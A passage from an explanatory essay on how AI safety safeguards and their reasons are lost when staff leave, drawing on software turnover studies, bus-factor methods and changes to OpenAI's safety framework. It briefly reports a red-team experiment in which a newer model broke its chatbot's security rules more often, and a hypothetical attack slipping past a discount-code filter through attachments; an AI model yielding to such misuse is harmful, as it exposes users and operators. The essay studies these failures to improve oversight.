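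A safeguard can also stop working when the model behind it changes. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* describes an experiment by SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Its researchers gave a financial-advice chatbot 11 security rules, which had worked fairly well with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. The researchers got better results after spending four to five hours writing new instructions from scratch. SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding such problems, and turnover played no part in the experiment. But if the person who wrote a chatbot's rules has left, colleagues may well copy the rules to a new model unchanged and assume they still work.

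### A pass mark nobody can explain

Before each release, the shop also tests the assistant on 300 sample emails. It passes if no more than three drafts contain a false promise, a pass mark of 99%. The former safety lead chose the pass mark and the number of emails but didn't write down why. She chose 99% because the shop then sent 2,000 drafts a day, so a 1% error rate meant 20 false promises a day, about as many as two supervisors could find and correct. She used 300 emails because a bad version could too easily pass a shorter test by luck.

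After she leaves, the shop grows to 10,000 drafts a day, so the same pass mark allows 100 false promises. Someone then cuts the test to 100 emails to save money and keeps the 99%, which now allows one mistake. If a new model makes a false promise in 2% of its drafts, twice the intended limit, its chance of passing a test of n emails with at most k mistakes is

P = Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × 0.02^i × 0.98^(n − i),

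where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i emails out of n. The chance is about 15% for the old test and 40% for the new one. The release form has shown a pass mark of 99% throughout.

A new safety lead who doesn't know why a minimum score was set at 99% will find it harder to defend. If a new model scores 98%, the product lead will ask whether one percentage point matters. The safety lead then has to either block the release without being able to explain why, or grant an exception that later teams will treat as the standard.

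OpenAI dealt with part of this problem in its 2023 framework by giving a "rationale for threshold" beside each risk level. In cybersecurity, a model reached the Medium level if it made attackers much more efficient at key tasks, for example by more than halving the time they needed. The rationale was that attacking computer systems is a scarce skill, so faster attackers would mean more or better attacks. This explains why speed matters, but not why the example was a factor of two rather than three. However, OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and said it would refine them, so a successor would at least know that the number was open to revision.

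### What Robillard's interviewees could not find

Robillard's interviews show how people at software companies cope when the person who knew why something was done has left. He identified 134 relevant passages in the transcripts and grouped his findings into four themes. The last column of the table applies these themes to the shop.

| Theme | At the software companies | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
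| Lacking guidance and information | Developers did not know how a feature should behave or why its author had ignored certain cases | Nobody knows whether the filter skips attachments on purpose |
| Relying on documentation | Documents were missing, out of date, badly organised or in an unsuitable format | The report on the May attack is filed under an old project name |
| Working with colleagues | A developer had to consult several teams before correcting a single line | Five people each remember part of the argument for the pass mark |
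| Recreating the knowledge | Developers took programs apart to find out how they worked | Testers have to rediscover the attack |

Guessing what code was meant to do is probably the biggest safety risk of these. One manager described looking at a former colleague's work and asking, "What was he trying to do, here?" If a program ignores certain cases, a reader can't tell from the code whether the author forgot them or had a good reason to leave them out. Another manager's team had a similar problem when a customer complained, because the program's current behaviour was not necessarily what its designers had intended.

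All the evidence about guessing intent came from one multinational company, where Robillard interviewed members of a software maintenance department. Two of the nine participants who later commented on his findings disagreed with the theme that included guessing intent. One of them worked at a small company and found it "troubling" that developers would have to work out the purpose of code. The problem may therefore be worse in large companies with old software.

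All nine participants recognised the problems with documentation. Some documents had never been written, and others were lost when their owners left. One developer described a colleague who "cleaned up everything, including the recordings" on leaving the company. Another sometimes needed an expert to find the right document, so it could become hard to find if that expert left. A manager at a small company had trouble following even their own notes because they had never run the program themselves.

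Asking the author early takes much less time than reconstructing the reason later. One developer had to spend three or four days, perhaps working more than eight hours a day, to understand a problem after knowledge was only partly handed over. A respondent at another company said reviewers there ask for a comment whenever new code has no obvious purpose. At the shop, one extra sentence about the May attack would have been enough to record the reason.

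### Where safety decisions differ from software

Robillard's developers could often recover what they had lost because they still had the program and could run it. Running a system would not recover the reasons for accepting a risk. The shop could run its assistant a thousand times to measure how often it offers excessive refunds, but the results would not explain why the former safety lead considered €50 tolerable. Her judgement depended partly on how much the shop was willing to lose and how it wanted to treat its customers.

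Customers also complain when an ordinary feature breaks, so developers learn that they have misunderstood something. But after the shop removes its filter, nothing may happen for two years. Interviews about software maintenance may therefore understate how long a lost safety reason can go unnoticed. They could also overstate it, because large AI companies write formal reports about their riskiest launches, while ordinary code is rarely documented so carefully. Robillard interviewed no safety leads, so his study can't show which difference matters more.

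Research on machine-learning teams suggests that reasons can be lost even when nobody leaves. Mailach and Siegmund, in *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software*, analysed 73 recorded talks and discussions, mostly by people in leading positions. They found that companies often struggled to pass a model from the team that developed it to the team that put it into a product. In some cases the product team rewrote the whole model and then had to check that the new version had the same properties. A team that doesn't know why a property matters for safety could easily leave it out of those checks.

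Secrecy is another difference. Robillard's interviewees could usually ask around, even if nobody answered. The former OpenAI employee who could never tell what the company had promised also told Obsolete that details about safety procedures were "very siloed", even for employees. This is one anonymous account, and it describes poor access to information that someone at OpenAI may have had, rather than knowledge lost through a departure. But staff turnover would make the problem worse, because an employee who can't see the records depends on knowing the right person to ask.

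OpenAI's 2025 framework lets employees request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. Employees can also report possible violations. This is a partial remedy, because they can't report a broken promise unless they know the company made it.

### Forgotten promises and withdrawn ones

When a company stops doing something it promised, it may have forgotten the promise, decided to withdraw it, or kept it on paper without following it. It can be difficult to tell which of these happened. One example is a change in OpenAI's safety framework concerning fine-tuning, which means giving a trained model further training for a particular task.

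In the 2023 version, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. Suppose a model answers 40% of a set of dangerous biology questions correctly, and OpenAI would consider 50% alarming. If fine-tuning on biology would raise the score to 60%, testing only the ordinary model would miss the danger.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that testers should match their methods to the access attackers are likely to have. It mentioned fine-tuning only as an example of a method to use if it plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model. OpenAI still planned to test versions that almost never refuse dangerous requests, but removing refusals does not train a model to be as good as possible at a dangerous task.

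The narrower rule is defensible, since outsiders can't retrain a model if they can't change its weights, and testing a retrained version takes time that staff could spend on more likely attacks. However, someone might steal the weights, and the company may train specialised versions for its own use.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Fortune (2025) reported that he was still happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework, and that other experts praised its clearer risk categories. In a post quoted by CyberScoop, Adler wrote that withdrawing a promise was better than leaving it in place and not following it, but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer about what it had done.

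OpenAI probably didn't forget this promise. Whoever wrote the new sentence about fine-tuning had evidently thought about when such tests were necessary, and the company's rules require the Safety Advisory Group to review changes to the framework. Yet the framework's list of 12 key changes doesn't include the dropped test. One item mentions only "more detail" on how OpenAI brings out a model's full abilities. The list does include OpenAI's decision to give less priority to safety drills, along with a reason.

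It is less clear how well OpenAI kept the original promise. The company reported using custom fine-tuning when it tested GPT-4o in 2024. But *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* found only limited evidence that OpenAI had followed through, although no other company had made such a commitment.

OpenAI did carry out the narrower version. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, it fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, to test whether the model could exceed the framework's danger thresholds. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account.

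Even when a company withdraws a promise deliberately, later employees may not learn why. Someone who joined OpenAI in 2026 could read the whole list of changes without learning that the wider promise had existed. She would have to compare the two versions line by line, and might still not find out why the company changed its mind. She would also have the newer Frontier Governance Framework to read, which overlaps with the older framework and which OpenAI wrote partly to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. One advantage of legal duties is that an outside authority can remind a company of them after everyone who wrote the original document has left.

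### Twitter after the 2022 departures

Twitter lost far more people at once than OpenAI's safety teams did. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and within days dismissed about half of its roughly 7,500 employees. Many others resigned later that autumn. Most of the site kept running, despite some former engineers' predictions that it would soon collapse, because software can keep applying rules that nobody still at the company fully understands.

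A Twitter outage in February 2023 has the clearest link to departed staff. Users who tried to post saw a message saying they had exceeded their daily limit. Platformer reported that an employee had accidentally deleted data from the internal service that set those limits, and that the team responsible for the service had left in November. Twitter published no investigation, and experienced people also delete data by mistake, so it isn't known whether that team would have prevented the outage.

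In March, a faulty configuration change stopped links and images from working. Platformer traced it to a project with only one engineer, while Musk blamed fragile code. There may have been nobody else to check the change, which could explain the failure even if the engineer knew the system well.

Musk's decision to move servers out of a Sacramento data centre in December 2022 also caused lasting problems, but it looks more like a leader overruling staff than a company forgetting how its systems worked. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, managers warned that a safe move would take months. Musk called the move a mistake and complained that he had not been told Twitter's code contained about 70,000 references to Sacramento. The managers may not have known about every reference, but they understood the risk well enough to object.

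The reports connect only the February failure to a particular team that had left, and even in that case someone deleted the data by accident. None of them describes a case like the shop's filter, where someone removes a safeguard on purpose because nobody remembers what it is for.

### Whether AI tools can keep the reasons

AI tools could make old explanations much easier to find, but they also write a growing share of the safeguards. Rohde (2026) says in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that Anthropic has reported that AI writes a very large share of its code, including about 90% of Claude Code, its programming tool.

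Suppose the shop's engineer asks an AI agent to stop the assistant from leaking discount codes. The agent tries several solutions, writes the filter and explains its choice. If the shop keeps the log, a future lead will have a better record than the old chat could provide. However, the engineer might see that the tests pass and accept the filter without asking why it doesn't check attachments. Nobody at the shop would then know the reason, so a future lead would have nobody to ask even if the engineer still worked there. The agent's explanation may also leave out considerations that affected the code.

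*Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to a worker's judgement once it enters a workplace AI system. In its example, a support worker corrects an AI assistant's answer to allow an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The company logs the correction and turns it into an example answer that the assistant can look up. Later, the company uses the correction to train an add-on to the model and builds that add-on into the next assistant. While the correction is still text, someone can find it and see who wrote it. After training, it is only a small change in the model's weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why the company approved the exception.

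Ekelhart and colleagues are mainly concerned that when a worker leaves, the company keeps the benefit of the worker's expertise while the worker loses access to it. Their analysis also shows how a company could keep a behaviour after losing the reason for it. They point out that a rule to delete logs after 90 days has no effect on a model that the company trained on those logs in the second week. An assistant trained on those logs could keep granting an exception long after the only explanation for it had disappeared. They propose recording the author, source and purpose of each contribution when it enters the system, along with any later models that use it.

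This depends on workers being willing to contribute. A safety lead who suspects the company will replace her with an assistant trained on her notes has a reason to write fewer. Ekelhart and colleagues cite research on workers who withhold knowledge, but don't test whether people withhold what they know about safety decisions.

Rohde is more worried about the people who remain. In this account, managers see good-looking AI output and conclude that they no longer need certain human skills, so they hire less and train fewer beginners. Nobody notices the loss until something unfamiliar goes wrong. At the shop, an AI tool might produce a neat safety report for every release, and the owners might decide not to replace the tester who used to write them. New employees would then have nobody to teach them to recognise a suspicious draft.

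Rohde's evidence includes a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools. That figure is out of date, because the tools have improved a great deal since. Another complaint from the trial, that the AI did not use important undocumented knowledge about the projects, may last longer, because a better model can make better guesses but still can't look up a reason that nobody recorded.

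Guessing the reason for a safeguard may sometimes be enough. *Knowledge Lever Risk Management for Software Engineering* (Chua and Ajila, 2026) argues that AI can partly reconstruct the reasons for a design from the code's change history, structure and tests. If the shop's engineer had saved the May email as a test case, an AI tool might well work out what the filter was for.

But Chua and Ajila also warn that AI can fill a company's records with "authoritative-looking falsehoods". An AI tool that finds no record of the attack might write that the filter blocks advertising. The next product lead could then remove the filter because the shop has a newer spam filter. A blank entry would have been safer, because she might have asked about the filter. Chua and Ajila recommend that people check AI-written documents before storing them and that companies label them as AI-written.

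They also simulated 5,000 possible ten-year futures for a software project. Its average knowledge score rose from 53 to 87 when the project used four kinds of measures, including pair programming and written records of decisions. They chose the model's values themselves because they had no data to estimate them, and AI tools were not among the measures they simulated. In their model, written knowledge S changes over time according to

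dS/dt = βH − γS − sudden losses,

where H is human expertise, β is the rate at which people turn it into documents, and γ is the rate at which documents go out of date. Records therefore grow only if people understand the system. AI tools may break this link, because they can produce thousands of pages about a system that nobody at the company understands.

| Paper | Main argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
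| Ekelhart and colleagues | Companies keep workers' judgement in AI systems after they leave | No new data; cites a study of more than 5,000 support workers |
| Rohde | AI output hides a gradual loss of human ability | No new data; draws on earlier studies |
| Chua and Ajila | AI can recover lost reasons or add false ones | A simulation with chosen values and without AI tools |

The strongest data come from a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, which Ekelhart and colleagues cite. An AI assistant trained on successful workers' conversations raised productivity by 15% on average, with the largest gains among beginners and less skilled workers. This shows that AI can pass on ways of working, but not that the beginners learned the reasons behind the advice, which they would need to notice when it no longer applied.

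A company could test how well an AI tool reconstructs the reasons behind safeguards. It could take 50 safeguards whose reasons it knows, hide the documents that explain them, and ask the tool to infer the reasons from the code and logs. If the tool got 35 right, the most important result would be whether it answered the other 15 incorrectly or with "unknown". An answer of "unknown" would lead someone to investigate, but a confident wrong answer could lead them to remove the safeguard.

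## What studies of software teams found when people left

Robillard's interviews show how a team can lose knowledge when someone leaves, but not how often its software gets worse afterwards. Other researchers have tried to measure this by comparing records of who changed which code with later defect reports. Their results conflict. Departures were associated with more defects at one company and fewer in another company's product, and they had no clear link with defects in five open-source projects.

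### Departures at Avaya and on Chrome

In 2010 Audris Mockus published a study of a large project at Avaya, which develops telephone switching software, examining whether customers reported more defects in code after organisational changes close to it, such as developers leaving or joining. Aranda (2011), in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*, reports that recent departures were associated with more defects, while arrivals were not. This may be because newcomers start with easy tasks. The code's technical complexity mattered more than any organisational factor, but the measures of organisational change still explained over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was. That figure covers several kinds of change, so departures alone probably explain less.

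Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015) repeated the analysis on Google's Chrome browser in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*. As in earlier research, code had more defects if it changed a lot, had many co-owners (developers who share the work on it) or had less experienced developers. But code with many co-owners also loses more people because more people work on it. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that code with more leavers or more joiners had fewer defects, which they called unexpected.

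Measuring departures as a share of co-owners, rather than as a number of people, can reverse the result. Suppose, as an invented example, that 8 of 40 co-owners leave one part of the code, which later has 20 defects, and 2 of 5 leave another, which later has 4. The first part lost more people and had more defects, but it lost only 20% of its co-owners, while the second lost 40% and had fewer defects. The Chrome study also included the number of co-owners as a separate factor, which should remove much of this effect, but perhaps not all.

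The companies were also in different situations, with Avaya laying people off and experimenting with outsourcing while Chrome's team was growing quickly. Laid-off developers may have little time or desire to explain their code, and their remaining colleagues have more work. A growing team has more people to take over work and check each other's changes. Mockus also found lower quality where developers worked at different sites, so moving the work elsewhere might have caused part of the damage he linked to departures.

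On Chrome, the state of the code may also have affected turnover, rather than the other way around. Developers may leave a part of the code when it is finished and works well, and managers may assign newcomers to the parts that are easiest to learn. Finally, Mockus compared files, whereas Donadelli and colleagues compared whole directories, where one badly neglected file can go unnoticed among many good ones.

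A shortage of experienced successors is a less convincing explanation. Wilson (2021), in *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss*, describes a later study by Rigby, Mockus and two colleagues of who took over abandoned files at both companies. At Avaya, 81% of the developers who took over a file had at least a year's experience, compared with 54% on Chrome. If experience were enough to prevent defects, Avaya should have coped better than Chrome.

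### Newcomers and leavers in five open-source projects

Foucault, Palyart and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software*, studied Angular.JS, Ansible, Jenkins, JQuery and Rails, five popular tools for building and running software. They divided each project into modules, or groups of files with similar features, and compared two consecutive six-month periods before a release. For each module they put the developers into these groups:

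- *External newcomers* worked on the module in the second period but on no part of the project in the first.
- *External leavers* worked on the module in the first period but on no part of the project in the second.
- *Internal newcomers* and *internal leavers* were active in both periods but started or stopped work on this module.
- *Stayers* worked on the module in both periods.

A few people do most of the work in open-source projects, so the researchers counted the lines of code that each group added or deleted instead of the number of people. Their own example has two modules and four developers. With invented line counts, it works like this:

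| Developer | First period | Second period | Activity that the researchers would record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 500 lines in module 1 | None | 500 for external leavers from module 1 |
| Bob | 200 lines in module 2 | 100 lines in module 2 | 150, the average, for stayers in module 2 |
| Jane | 80 lines in module 2 | 120 lines in module 1 | 80 for internal leavers from module 2 and 120 for internal newcomers to module 1 |
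| Alan | None | 300 lines in module 2 | 300 for external newcomers to module 2 |

They then compared each kind of activity with the density of bug fixes, which is the number of bug fixes made after the release divided by the size of the module. They identified the fixes by hand because only 53% and 61% of the fixes found by two of the best automatic methods were real. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. An interval entirely above zero is good evidence that modules with more of that activity had more bugs for their size.

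| Project | External newcomers | External leavers | Stayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angular.JS | 0.12 to 0.69 | −0.56 to 0.16 | 0.23 to 0.83 |
| Ansible | −0.21 to 0.68 | −0.30 to 0.70 | −0.15 to 0.76 |
| Jenkins | 0.30 to 0.75 | −0.05 to 0.51 | 0.05 to 0.63 |
| JQuery | −0.02 to 0.73 | −0.40 to 0.44 | 0.09 to 0.84 |
| Rails | 0.09 to 0.57 | −0.23 to 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.58 |

More work by external newcomers was associated with more bugs in three of the five projects, while work by external leavers showed no clear link to bugs in any of them. Mockus found the opposite at Avaya. Moves within a project also showed little association with bugs, as only one of the ten intervals for internal newcomers and leavers excluded zero.

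Foucault and colleagues concluded that external turnover harms quality, but their evidence for this is weak. Work by newcomers was associated with more bugs in three projects, but so was work by stayers in four. Busy modules may simply have more bugs, whoever works on them. The researchers tried to separate newcomers' activity from other factors, such as a module's size, but their models fitted the data too poorly to do this. They also could not reliably identify who had introduced each bug.

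The results also don't show that departures are harmless. The projects had only 23 to 60 modules each, so the intervals are wide, and the one for leavers from Ansible ranges from a modest benefit to serious harm. Most people who leave an open-source project may also have little knowledge to take with them. At least 80% of the developers in these projects were newcomers or leavers at any given time. Of the 50 people who stayed longest, 48 had some financial interest in the project, for instance because their employer used it. These 50 are more like the staff of an AI company than the casual contributors are.

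The software used to extract the data can also affect the results. In *Oops!... I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) used four tools to repeat three influential studies of how developers work together and the quality of their code. The main conclusions of two studies held with every tool, but in the third, the differences between tools were large enough to change the conclusion.

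### Former engineers and failures in Windows Vista

*The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) combined Microsoft's code and staff records to test whether the structure of the organisation that built Windows Vista could predict which parts of the system would fail. The study examined 3,404 binaries, the compiled files that make up Windows, and counted failures in the first six months after release.

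The researchers used eight measures of the organisation. One was the number of engineers who had worked on a binary but had left Microsoft by the release date. They included it because a successor might not know why the original engineers had chosen a design or fixed a bug as they did. The other measures covered the number of current engineers and edits, and how widely responsibility for a binary was spread across the company.

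With the eight organisational measures, the model had a precision of 86.2%, which is the share of binaries predicted to fail that were failure-prone. Its recall, the share of failure-prone binaries that it found, was 84.0%. If 100 binaries were failure-prone, the model would find 84 of them and raise about 13 false alarms. It did better than five models that used more traditional information, such as code complexity.

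Caglayan, Turhan and colleagues (2015), in *Merits of Organizational Metrics in Defect Prediction*, repeated the test on part of a large commercial database system. They predicted defects in 4,855 functions, which are much smaller pieces of code than binaries.

| Information used for the prediction | Vista: precision | Vista: recall | Database: precision | Database: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
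| Organisation | 86.2% | 84.0% | 66.2% | 73.1% |
| Amount of change to the code | 78.6% | 79.9% | 62.9% | 61.6% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% | 61.0% | 80.9% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% | 99.0% |
| Dependencies between parts | 74.4% | 69.9% | – | – |
| Share of code that tests cover | 83.8% | 54.4% | – | – |

On the database, bugs found before release predicted defects better than the organisational measures did. Caglayan and colleagues could not test one of those measures, the number of former engineers, because no developer left during the period they studied.

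The Vista results are weak evidence about the effect of departures alone. All eight measures improved the predictions, but Nagappan and colleagues did not publish how much weight the model gave to each. A binary that many former engineers worked on may also be old and heavily edited, and could fail for those reasons.

Their figures on experience are more useful for understanding institutional memory. On average, 31 engineers worked on each binary that Vista inherited from earlier versions of Windows, but only two of them had worked on the same binary for Windows Server 2003, the release before Vista. Another 15 had written code for earlier versions of Windows. About a third of all Vista engineers had contributed to Windows XP or Server 2003, but 61% had a manager who had done so, because many experienced engineers had been promoted. Much of the institutional memory was therefore still at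 Microsoft, among the managers of the people writing the code.

### How to calculate a bus factor

The bus factor, also called the truck factor, is the smallest number of people whose departure would stall a project. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, devised a widely used way to estimate it from the history of the code. For each file, they give every developer an authorship score:

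score = 3.293 + 1.098F + 0.164D − 0.321 ln(1 + C)

F is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. D is the number of changes the developer made to it, and C is the number of changes by everyone else. A developer counts as an author if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file.

Suppose Ana created a file at the online shop and changed it 10 times, and Ben changed it six times. Ana scores 3.293 + 1.098 + 1.640 − 0.321 ln 7 ≈ 5.41, and Ben scores 3.293 + 0.984 − 0.321 ln 11 ≈ 3.51. Ben's score is 65% of Ana's, so Ana is the sole author. If Ben made three more changes, his score would rise to 4.00 and Ana's would fall to 5.29. He would then become an author too, because his score would be 76% of hers.

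The method then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, and keeps removing the next one until fewer than half of the files have an author left. The number of people removed is the bus factor. For a program with ten files, the list of authors might be:

| Developer | Author of files |
|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Ben | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Carla | 8, 9 |
| Deniz | 10 |

If Ana leaves, files 1 to 4 have no author. File 5 still has Ben, so six of the ten files are covered and the calculation continues. If Ben leaves too, files 5, 6 and 7 lose their last author. Only files 8, 9 and 10 are then covered, which is less than half, so the bus factor is two.

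Suppose file 10 contains the rule that sends refunds over €50 to a supervisor. If Deniz resigns, the shop will have no author of that rule, but its bus factor will still be two. The method treats every file as equally important, which was one of the objections developers raised when Avelino and colleagues asked about the results.

### How often projects lose their key developers

Avelino and colleagues applied the method to 133 popular projects and found that 65% had a bus factor of one or two. The Linux kernel had the highest, at 57. They then asked developers whether their project would be in trouble if the people the method had identified left. Developers of 24 projects agreed, those of six partly agreed, and those of 27 disagreed, mostly because they expected others to take over.

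A larger study three years later showed that some of the disagreement was justified. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) covered 1,932 popular projects and found that 315 (16%) had lost all their key developers at least once. Of those, 128 (41%) survived, meaning that at least one new key developer emerged after the last such loss. One new key developer was enough in 86% of the projects that survived, and in 64% the recovery came within a year.

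In just over half of the surviving projects, all the new key developers had contributed before the old ones left. Among the 33 rescuers who answered the researchers' questions, the most common reason for taking over was that they used the software themselves. Their main difficulties were a lack of time and getting permission to change the official copy of the code. A company can solve both by giving a successor time and access rights before the old lead leaves.

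The figures depend on how the researchers defined a departure: they counted developers as gone if their last change came at least a year before the project's most recent one. About 18% of key developers had returned after a break longer than that. The 41% also measures only whether projects survived, not whether their developers' knowledge did. A new maintainer can keep the software running without learning why the old one rejected a particular design.

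Counting one developer as two people, for example because they use two email addresses, can make a project look safer than it is. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) covers 189.9 million projects and uses a simpler bus factor, the number of people who made half of all changes. Merging duplicate identities raised the share of projects with a bus factor of one from 90.15% to 96.48%. The collection presumably includes many small personal projects, so these percentages are weak evidence about a company's main products.

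Even an accurate bus factor describes what happens if the most important people all leave together, which is unusual. Rigby and colleagues simulated departures at Avaya and on Chrome and counted the files that would lose their experts. They found that simple bus factors exaggerated the likely loss, but that losses varied widely and the worst could be more than five times the expected loss. A team that normally loses the experts on 20 files in a quarter should therefore be prepared to lose the experts on 100. Wilson reports that having successors could reduce the expected loss by up to 15%.

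### What engineers said the measure misses

A product or safety lead may have a lot of influence without writing any code. *Bus Factor In Practice* (Jabrayilzade, Tüzün and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a senior engineer who rarely writes code but reviews other people's work and takes part in discussions. A bus factor calculated from code alone would leave out this person, who may know the project better than anyone. One developer told Avelino and colleagues that the measure was mostly about "institutional memory getting lost", which no automatic system could capture unless all of a project's communication was public.

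Jabrayilzade and colleagues interviewed 12 engineers and surveyed 269, mostly from outside JetBrains, the software company where some of the researchers worked. The respondents ranked code changes as the most important way to create and share knowledge, followed by code reviews. Most thought a project would be in trouble if fewer than 20% of its files lost their experts, a much stricter limit than the 50% in Avelino's method. With a 20% limit, the bus factor in the ten-file example would be one, because Ana's departure leaves 40% of the files without an author.

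Respondents also disagreed about how quickly people forget. Their median estimate was that a developer forgets half of what they know about a file in four months. If that is roughly right, someone who wrote a safeguard two years ago may not be able to explain it even if they still work at the company.

Several interviewees had taken over projects after the last expert had left. Recovering from one such loss took up to six person-months, and some teams had to rewrite parts of the software from scratch. Former colleagues who did answer questions tended to reply in general terms when the team needed details.

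The researchers tried to improve estimates of the bus factor by adding data on code reviews and meetings. They tested their method on 13 JetBrains projects, comparing its results with the engineers' own estimates. It was off by 5.46 people on average, compared with 5.80 for Avelino's method. The lack of review data for some projects may explain why the improvement was small. Even complete meeting records would not show whether a safety lead who attended had persuaded the others to delay a release.

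*Invisible Labor* (2025), which draws on interviews about why long-term contributors leave open-source projects, argues that successful projects depend on skills besides programming and that a leader's departure can be very disruptive.

### Recent evidence from machine learning

Nobody has yet repeated the Avaya or Vista studies on teams that build AI products. The closest recent evidence is *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026), which covers 28 tools that such teams use to test whether someone can make a model fail, for instance by slightly altering its input. Five were still active, 22 were inactive and one was archived. The study did not examine why work had stopped. Some developers may have left, and others may have considered their tool finished. Either way, a safety team that relies on an inactive tool may find that it does not work with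 new models.

*Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* (2025), a study of the risks companies face when they use open-source software, describes a problem that a departure clearly caused. An AI engineer's team relied on a tool for labelling training data, but the tool's developer graduated and nobody else maintained it. Eventually the team could install it only with a list of compatible software versions that the engineer happened to have saved on a personal computer. If that engineer had also left, the team might have lost the tool.

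AI-written code could make projects depend on even fewer people. Bus factors are usually calculated by assuming that people understand the code they submit, which may not be true if an AI model wrote it. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) simulated this for 24 projects by assuming that AI had written various shares of the code. Of the 120 bus factors calculated, 86 fell, by a median of two people, and one rose. The true effect depends on how carefully developers read what the AI writes.

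Core developers, who do most of a project's work, seem to check AI-written code more carefully than occasional contributors do. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found that core developers more consistently waited until the code had passed every automatic check before accepting it, and that some of them made much larger corrections first. A project that loses them could therefore accept more faulty code, even if it produces as much code as before. The study did not test this, because it did not follow projects after core developers left.

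### When turnover helps

Foucault and colleagues summarise why some researchers expect moderate turnover to improve a team's work. If nobody new joins, a team's knowledge can become outdated and narrow because its members increasingly know the same things. Newcomers bring different experience and are less attached to old habits. At the online shop, a new safety lead might notice a gap in the tests that her predecessor no longer saw. A study of Wikipedia suggested that moderate turnover can make collaboration more successful if the new knowledge outweighs the knowledge lost when editors leave.

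Another theory is that the least satisfied people usually leave, so those who remain work better together. This argument can be misleading for safety work. Jan Leike and David Robinson were dissatisfied with OpenAI because they thought it gave safety too little attention. A company that loses its critics may have more pleasant meetings, quicker launches and remaining staff who report being happier. Software studies would not detect any harm until users reported faults.

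Moving to another job in the same company can keep people interested in their work, and people whose careers are blocked can become less committed. Foucault and colleagues found no sign that such moves improved the software, but they did not measure commitment.

The Chrome results and the success of the five open-source projects despite constant changes of staff are both consistent with a benefit from turnover. But Foucault and colleagues chose those projects partly because they were popular and successful, which excludes projects that turnover might have ruined. The effect of turnover may also vary with a project's prospects. *Incubation and Beyond* (2025), a study of open-source projects at the Apache Software Foundation, found different links between turnover and code quality in projects the foundation accepted permanently and those it retired.

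### From software defects to unsafe releases

These studies cover developers and defects, while the question about AI companies concerns leads and unsafe releases. Defects in ordinary software often come from someone misunderstanding the code. A release can be unsafe even if all the code works as intended, because a manager accepted too high a risk or cancelled a test. Losing one of 31 engineers on a Windows binary is also hardly comparable to losing the only person who can refuse a launch. Studies of managers in hospitals and industrial plants are more comparable in this respect.

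Serious accidents are also much rarer than bugs, which makes their causes hard to study statistically. Suppose 2% of launches normally lead to a serious incident, and a recent change of safety lead doubles the risk to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

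launches after a change of lead, and as many without one. Even if the effect were real, no single company could provide enough cases.

Researchers could instead study more common warning signs, such as a shortened test or a safety report that appears after the launch. If these happened in 20% of ordinary launches and 40% of launches after a change of lead, about 80 launches of each kind would be enough to detect the difference. Several companies together might have that many. They would have to share the dates of every change of lead. They would also have to include cancelled launches, or the study would miss cases where a new lead stopped an unsafe release.

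## What safety-critical industries found about changes of leadership

AI companies have had few disasters to study compared with older industries. When David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left in October 2026, he urged AI companies to learn from those industries (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026).

Robinson wrote in an essay for The Atlantic that OpenAI usually works by trial and error. The company releases a product, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards, a method it calls "iterative deployment". He objected that this method guarantees occasional failures, which get bigger as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

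Robinson wanted stronger incentives from outside the companies, but thought rules and laws would not be enough without a change of culture. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, presented Robinson's argument as a call for regulation. According to Bot Mutiny, Robinson wrote that none of the colleagues he had met at OpenAI had worked on aircraft safety or run a nuclear reactor. Constantin quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do."

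OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. It listed stronger security in its research and testing environments, training models to do tasks responsibly, more work with outside evaluators, and better monitoring during training. These measures address some of Robinson's concerns about safeguards, but none would bring in people with experience running a reactor or an airline.

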